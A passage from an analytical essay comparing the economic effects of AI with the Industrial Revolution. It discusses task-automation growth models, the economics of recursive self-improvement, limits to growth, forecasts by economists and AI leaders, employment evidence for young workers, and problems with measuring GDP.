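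The calculation leaves out what happens to the workers whose tasks are automated. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that they move to the remaining tasks. In the example, twice as many people then do the remaining half of the work, so output rises fourfold instead of twofold. The actual increase is probably somewhere between the two, because an accountant can't quickly become a nurse or an electrician.

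Their version also shows why growth might come late. If all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by 23 per cent, while going from 80 to 90 per cent automated multiplies it by four. We would therefore expect slow growth in the early years even if explosive growth came later, so slow early growth is weak evidence for either side.

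### How fast do the weak links disappear?

To estimate the pace, Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines had taken over. By these estimates, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Labour's share of income fell only from 65 to 58 per cent over the same period, because the tasks people still did became relatively more expensive.

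By one calculation, machines became more productive at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Most growth since 1950 came from shifting tasks from people to these machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened.

These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

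They then simulated the future under two assumptions about machines. In one, machines throughout the economy keep improving at their average past rate. In the other, they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in the past | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
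| If machines can eventually do every task | Explosive growth, but more than 75 years away | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% |

On the slower path, average income in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than with steady growth. The faster path starts in 2020 at about twice rich countries' actual growth rate, so the real economy is already behind it. The final 0.5 per cent is the rate at which people get better at their own tasks, and Jones and Tonetti chose it by introspection.

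The slower path is also close to explosive growth. By their approximate formula, growth accelerates without limit if machines take over more than about 1.75 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and their estimate for the slower path is 1.7 per cent. A slightly higher rate would still take many decades to matter, but it would completely change the eventual result.

Their paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have changed between versions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a blog reply to an earlier version, quotes a scenario in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. The reply attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links.

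Another reply, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), reports that the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper has 13 per cent growth in 2040. The reply predicts at least 30 per cent because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows for. The disagreement is mainly about dates. If AI could do every task by 2035, Jones and Tonetti's model would also produce explosive growth soon afterwards. Past data can't rule out such a break from earlier trends, but their fastest scenario already assumes that the whole economy automates at the computer industry's pace, so anyone who expects faster growth needs strong evidence from AI itself.

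### Can AI speed up its own improvement?

Evidence of this kind might appear first in AI companies, where better AI systems help to build the next ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether this loop is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing. Progress then accelerates if

return to research × response of research to AI ability × response of AI ability to better algorithms > 1

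They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

1. Algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year, while research inputs have also roughly tripled. That makes the return to research about 1.
2. The third term is about 6.5, from the past relationship between computing and scores on the index.
3. The second term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

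To estimate the actual effect, they compared two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff more recently reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, whereas 15 per cent a point would have required more than a ninefold gain.

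Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think even the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, and engineers' work is only part of research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests an average since early 2025 may already be out of date.

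The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. On that estimate, if research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would be about 7 per cent and the loop would already be strong enough. Their conclusion is a reasonable best guess, but it could easily be wrong in either direction.

A strong loop inside AI companies also might not raise growth elsewhere. AI might become very good at tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, but improve slowly at messier work. Research could also speed up for a while and then stall on a part that AI doesn't help with.

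### What might limit growth after labour?

As land became less important in Britain, machines and workers became more important. If labour became less important now, something else would probably take its place.

The world is far from the physical limits on energy and land. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and towns and cities cover only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land. Even if output could grow only a hundredfold before reaching these limits, growth of 30 per cent a year could last for 17 years.

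The pace of building may be a tighter limit. China's economy grew about 10 per cent a year for long periods and 15 per cent in its best years, with enormous investment. Explosive growth would require building power stations, factories and data centres about twice as fast as in those best years. AI might help, but existing factories would still have to make the new equipment.

Chips are scarce too. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. Cunningham and colleagues cite recent growth in computing capacity of about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate the shortage would soon end, but spending on chips can't keep growing much faster than the economy that pays for it.

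Local opposition is already stopping some construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth of projects over three years.

Governments could also restrict AI directly. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country that held back would give up a lot of money and military power. They point to Britain, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving. Smugglers got machines and plans out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

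This precedent is weaker than it seems. Britain was trying to keep machines from foreigners, not to stop its own manufacturers from using them. A law that requires a human doctor or judge is much easier to enforce than a ban on exporting blueprints, and it would create a weak link that better technology couldn't remove.

### What to look for

The modest rise in rents showed that land had become less important. The equivalent sign today would be wages that rise only modestly while capital and output grow very fast. Labour's share of income would fall throughout the economy, including at the firms that make chips, build data centres and supply electricity. Each dollar of capital would also have to produce more. Otherwise, the economy could automate every job and still grow at only 3.3 per cent, as in the first case of the capital-only model.

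A falling labour share would not be enough to show that growth had escaped today's limit, since the share fell after 2000 without any lasting acceleration in growth. Nor is a fall strictly necessary. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's faster path, growth explodes while labour keeps more than 60 per cent of income, because ever more productive machines support people working on a shrinking set of tasks. Wages would then rise rapidly along with output, and growth would have escaped today's limit, though not in the way coal let Britain escape the limit of land.

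The share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year may therefore be a better early sign, although economists still have no reliable way to measure it. Land's importance took about a century to fall by nearly half. If labour's share fell at the same pace from its 2023 level, it would not drop below 32 per cent until around 2120. For explosive growth to arrive by 2040 through the same route, labour's share would have to fall that far in less than a fifth of the time.

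## How is the comparison used today, and what does the evidence of 2025 and 2026 show?

Labour's share of income will probably be a slow signal, but economists, AI executives and governments already use the Industrial Revolution to forecast the next ten years. They focus on different aspects of it: its size, how long it took, the countries it left behind, or how slowly its machines spread. Some draw opposite conclusions from the same historical fact.

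### A larger change in less time

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released *We Must Act Now* (2026), a short statement published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. They think AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could cause an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They list large-scale job losses among the risks and much higher living standards among the gains. Two days later the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, ranging from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

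The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the signatories agreed only on what "may" and "could" happen. Someone who gives such a transformation a 5 per cent chance could honestly sign. Daron Acemoglu signed, although in 2024 he estimated that AI would add no more than 1.6 per cent to American GDP over ten years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reports that he has since become more worried about near-term disruption. Tom Cunningham helped organise the statement, although he and his colleagues had concluded that AI's feedback loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. The list shows that economists with very different politics and forecasts take the possibility seriously, but not how likely they think it is.

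Anton Korinek, another organiser and an economist on leave at Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas "AI may give us only a few years".

The delays Korinek refers to gave people time to prepare, but they were also periods of reorganisation. American factory owners spent much of the delay in electrification rearranging production around electric motors, and productivity rose once they had done so. If adopting AI requires the same kind of reorganisation, it can't transform the whole economy in a few years, however fast the systems improve. Korinek's conclusion holds only if AI systems do much of the reorganising themselves or if new firms, which have nothing to reorganise, quickly replace the old ones.

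Even without that, he could be right about particular groups of workers. A few fast-moving firms can ruin a trade long before national productivity changes much, as happened to the hand-loom weavers of Manchester.

### Ten times the size and ten times the speed

In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described AI as "10 times the impact the Industrial Revolution was, 10 times faster", with the change taking a decade instead of a century. He multiplied the two to get a hundred Industrial Revolutions and said that was probably an underestimate. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes nearly the same words from a podcast, where he specified that he meant AGI and gave it a "very good chance" of arriving within five years.

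Hassabis didn't say what he was measuring. Suppose it is income per person. At the growth rates that Broadberry and Wallis estimate, British income per person rose by about 84 per cent between 1750 and 1850, or 0.61 per cent a year. His claim could then mean at least two things:

- Income per person gains ten times as much, in a tenth of the time. It rises about 9.4-fold in a decade, which takes growth of 25 per cent a year.
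- Income per person grows a hundred times as fast. That is 61 per cent a year, and income rises about 117-fold in a decade.

The speed comparison is just as imprecise. Estimates of how long Britain's transition took range from 19 years to more than 250, depending on the dates used, so a tenth of that ranges from about two years to more than 25.

Hassabis uses the Industrial Revolution to describe the size of the change he expects from AI, which he puts at ten times larger. The history of Britain between 1750 and 1850 gives no reason to expect a change of that size. He expects it because he thinks AGI would be a general tool for science and would speed up progress in nearly every field. His forecast therefore depends on whether AGI arrives when he expects and whether faster science quickly leads to faster production.

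He is less certain about the near term than the slogan suggests. On the podcast he said that AI was "a bit overhyped" for the next year, that current systems still fail at simple things, and that AGI requires several major advances, including the ability to keep learning and to plan over long periods. At Stanford he criticised some of his peers for sounding too sure. He also runs one of the companies building AGI, which is a reason to treat his dates with some caution.

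### A second Great Divergence

The Industrial Revolution made some countries much richer than others, and the White House Council of Economic Advisers has asked whether AI will do the same. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) argues that some countries already lead clearly in AI investment, in the performance of their systems and in how much people use them. Private investors put more than $470 billion into American AI between 2013 and 2024, compared with about $50 billion in the European Union.

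The Council asked whether a second divergence would occur, and considered only AI that does some but not all human tasks. It was also arguing for the administration's policies, which take up the last part of the report.

A country can lead in building AI without gaining the most from it. Hassabis pointed out that people anywhere can use roughly what the leading laboratories have within a few months. A Chinese manufacturer in 1820 had no comparable access to British machinery. But if most of the income from AI goes to the owners of the data centres it runs on, a country could use AI every day and still fall behind.

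The Council's growth figures don't settle this. The Council found that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5 per cent a year between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, against 1.1 per cent for the G7 group of rich countries. But the gap probably has little to do with who leads in AI, because Japan belongs to both groups and Pax Silica also includes Qatar, whose economy differs from those of the G7 in many ways besides AI.

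### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the history of technology to argue for a slow transition. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He expects everything about work to change "yet mostly stay the same", and he wants governments to help AI spread and to make society more resilient.

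The argument divides technological change into stages, and a talk from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, explains the later ones. After companies launch products, early users work out what the products are good for, how to fit them into their work, and which risks to avoid. Then other people, whole industries and sometimes the law have to adapt, which takes longest. The historical example is again the electrification of factories. The argument concludes that people and organisations will also set the pace of the AI transition, even if laboratories improve their systems every month.

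Korinek starts from the same delays but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He attributes them to features of older technologies that AI may not share, while Narayanan and Kapoor attribute them to people and institutions, which haven't changed much. The history of electricity supports Narayanan and Kapoor better than the history of steam does. Steam's delay came mainly from slow invention, so that kind of delay might shrink if AI speeds up research.

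In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. She is right that gradual early effects can't settle the question, since effects also start slowly in the models of full automation. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because adaptation takes time, a reason that doesn't depend on the early data. To answer that, a critic has to show that AI systems will do the adapting, or that firms can profit from AI without much adaptation.

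### Money spent so far

AI has already affected GDP through construction. The Council estimates that AI-related investment raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025. It compares this with American railway investment, which rose from 0.2 per cent of GDP in 1830 to a peak of 2.6 per cent in 1854. The comparison is rough, as the Council's staff acknowledge, because the AI figure measures a rise in GDP and the railway figures measure a share of it.

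The 1.3 per cent figure does not rule out the lowest estimates of AI's effect on the economy, such as Acemoglu's range of 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over ten years, although the Council thinks it seems to. An annual rate of 1.3 per cent that lasts for half a year raises GDP by only about 0.65 per cent, which is below Acemoglu's range. More importantly, Acemoglu was estimating the extra output from using AI. A new data centre counts towards GDP in the year a company builds it, even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it.

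### More code than software

Programming is probably the best place to look for an early effect, because AI systems are good at it and many programmers use them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

Simple arithmetic can produce a gap like this. Suppose a programmer spends 36 per cent of her time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, testing it and talking to customers. Suppose also that AI lets her write code 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180 per cent.

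1. A release that used to take 100 hours needed 36 hours of coding and 64 hours of other work.
2. The coding now takes 36 / 2.8 = 13 hours, and the other work still takes 64.
3. She finishes a release in 77 hours instead of 100, so she can produce 30 per cent more releases in a year.

The 36 per cent is a value that fits, not one the researchers measured, and other explanations are possible. Programmers might use the extra code to improve each release, or they might never use a lot of it. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat activity as output. The same problem affects the AI companies' own figures, such as the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

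Both sides can cite the 30 per cent gain as evidence. It is large for a technology that most firms have used for only a few years, and electric motors helped factories far less when they were equally new. But the gain is also much smaller than the gain in the task that AI does best, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

### Jobs for young workers

Most workers have not yet lost their jobs to AI. American unemployment was 4.4 per cent in December 2025, and the Council cites research that found no correlation between a job's exposure to AI and unemployment.

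The evidence is worse for people starting their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors updated their study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with more data in August 2026. They still found no widespread displacement, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen 19 per cent behind that of their peers, a wider gap than before. Brynjolfsson also tracks 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations with the research arm of ADP, a payroll company. In those data, according to Lichtenberg, employment in exposed jobs is shrinking by more than 4 per cent a year for this age group. At that rate it would halve in less than 17 years.

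These results depend on how researchers decide which jobs AI affects. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five ways of identifying them. Two look at what workers use AI systems for, one relies on experts' views of which skills AI could replace, one asks ChatGPT to grade its own usefulness, and one counts job advertisements that mention AI skills. The five differ most on the jobs that people worry about most, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. A gap of 19 per cent on one measure might therefore be noticeably larger or smaller on another. Firms could also have cut back on hiring young programmers for reasons unrelated to AI.

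The Council is more optimistic. Its main precedent dates from 1865, when the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient use of coal had increased the demand for it. Demand for labour could rise in the same way if AI makes workers more productive, firms pass the savings on as lower prices, and customers respond by buying a lot more.

Suppose AI doubles what each programmer produces and the price of software falls by half. If customers then buy three times as much software, firms need 50 per cent more programmers, but if they buy only one and a half times as much, firms need 25 per cent fewer. The Council thinks something like the first case may be happening to radiologists, whom people once expected AI to replace and whose employment is now historically high. It accepts that AI could be an exception if it becomes able to work as independently as people do, because extra demand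 would then not have to create more jobs.

Engels' pause is a reason not to be too reassured by low unemployment. Economists looking for a modern version would have to examine pay as well as jobs.

### What economists expect for growth

The Council collected estimates of how much AI will add to GDP. The estimates that cover a fixed period come from Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the consultancies Oxford Economics and PricewaterhouseCoopers, the bank Goldman Sachs, and Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements. The last column shows how much extra growth per year would produce each total.

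| Estimate | Total effect on GDP | Period | Extra growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.9 to 1.6% | 10 years | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 1.5% | 10 years | 0.15 |
| Oxford Economics (2024) | 1.8 to 4% | 8 years | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers (2025) | 1 to 15% | 10 years | 0.1 to 1.4 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 7% | 10 years | 0.7 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) | 20 to 45% | 10 years | 1.8 to 3.8 |

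The highest estimate is about fifty times the lowest. For comparison, the Council cites a 2010 study's estimate that information technology had raised American GDP by about 14 per cent.

How these forecasts compare with the Industrial Revolution depends on whether the rise in growth is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. By Clancy's figures, British growth per person rose by about 0.95 percentage points. Goldman Sachs expects a rise nearly as large, and Aldasoro and colleagues expect a much larger one. As a ratio, however, none of the forecasts comes close to the tenfold rise that many people have in mind. The forecasts also cover only a decade, whereas British growth stayed at its higher rate for generations.

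All six estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human labour, and four of them date from 2024 or earlier, before AI agents could do much work by themselves. The Council contrasts them with a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task and growth rises to 45 per cent a year. Growth expectations have risen somewhat since then. Moll and Imas's 2026 baseline of 4 to 5 per cent implies an acceleration of 2 to 3 percentage points.

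The range in these forecasts comes mainly from how many tasks each forecaster assumes AI will do, and has little to do with history. Forecasters who assume AI will do a few tasks predict a gain of a fraction of a percentage point, while those who assume it will do all of them predict explosive growth.

### Could technology leap while GDP doesn't?

People in this debate use GDP to measure economic change, but in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Philip Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, argues that this measure could fail badly. He expects AI to bring probably the largest economic transformation of all time, but he doesn't expect growth figures to show it reliably.

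His argument starts from how statisticians add different goods together. Leaving out investment, government and trade, the calculation is

real growth = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Suppose people buy only food, and its quantity grows by 5 per cent a year, so real growth is also 5 per cent. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of concerts grows by only 1 per cent a year. People already have plenty to eat, so they spend a growing share of their money on music.

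- When half of all spending goes on concerts, real growth is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 per cent.
- When nine-tenths does, it is 1.4 per cent.

People have as much food as they would have had anyway, and they also have music. They are better off than if nobody had invented the quartet, yet their economy grows more slowly. If all the musicians then stopped playing, people would again have only food, but measured GDP would be lower than if there had never been concerts. Measured GDP therefore depends on the path the economy took as well as on what people have at the end.

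Trammell's problem arises whenever people spend their money differently as they get richer, which they always do. It would remain even if perfect versions of Brynjolfsson's surveys fixed the separate problem of free digital services.

In a more extreme model, he imagines an economy that produces something like books. Technology eventually makes each book free and unlimited, but by then readers have moved on to newer books that are still scarce. Production of each title grows explosively in turn, while the economy's overall growth rate stays constant forever. He tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been steady for so long. If so, the fact that growth did not accelerate in the computer age is weaker evidence that computers changed little.

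Trammell shows only that this can happen. He acknowledges that some new goods, such as computer chips, have grown far faster than average and raised measured growth. Using this idea to explain two centuries of steady growth would require evidence that spending kept moving towards slow-growing new goods by about the right amount.

He also gives odds. Assuming machines can do everything, he takes his central case from the octopus, which can produce 250,000 offspring in a year. Robots that copied themselves as quickly would raise growth to millions of times today's rate. His uncertainty is enormous, and he sees a one in four chance that growth peaks at less than ten times today's rate even then. He also gives a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as land, beaches or the human touch, holds growth below that level first. Together these make

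1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2

Someone who expects AI to change the world more than steam did still thinks there is about an even chance that GDP growth will ever exceed 20 or 30 per cent a year. He says he is better at having ideas than at weighing them, and the odds are only rough guesses. But they show that forecasting a huge transformation is different from forecasting explosive GDP growth, though people often treat the two as the same claim.

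If AI can bring a change "larger than the Industrial Revolution" without faster GDP growth, slow growth can't refute a prediction of such a change, so anyone who makes one should name another measure in advance. Trammell suggests energy use as a measure of how fast people are using up natural resources. For well-being, he proposes combining interest rates with the amount people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, which tends to rise as their lives get better.

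### Which measures would move first?

The Council treats productivity as a lagging measure. Much of the gain of the 1990s, for example, came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. It looks to investment, the performance of AI systems and adoption for earlier signs. Together with the evidence on jobs and software, that suggests a rough order:

1. **Investment and computing power.** The computing used to train a leading AI system has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. This moves first because companies build before they sell.
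2. **Performance.** Test scores rise and the cost of a given task falls.
3. **Use and revenue.** Leading AI companies' revenues have roughly tripled each year, so customers are paying for something.
4. **Hiring in exposed jobs.** Firms can stop recruiting juniors before they reorganise anything else.
5. **Finished output.** Firms that use AI release more software, treat more patients or complete more buildings with the same staff.
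6. **National productivity, then wages and labour's share of income.** The productivity J-curve could even push the first of these down for a while.

The measures that move first are the least useful for distinguishing between the forecasts. Investment would rise sharply in a bubble as well as in a transformation, and rising test scores are as compatible with slow diffusion as with a transformation. The first four measures have already moved, but both Korinek and Narayanan could have predicted that.

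They should start to differ at the fifth. If AI systems learn to plan, test and sell software in addition to coding it, software releases should catch up with coding activity within a few years, and other industries should follow. If people still have to do the planning, testing and selling, the gap between 180 and 30 per cent should persist or widen even as the systems get better at writing code.
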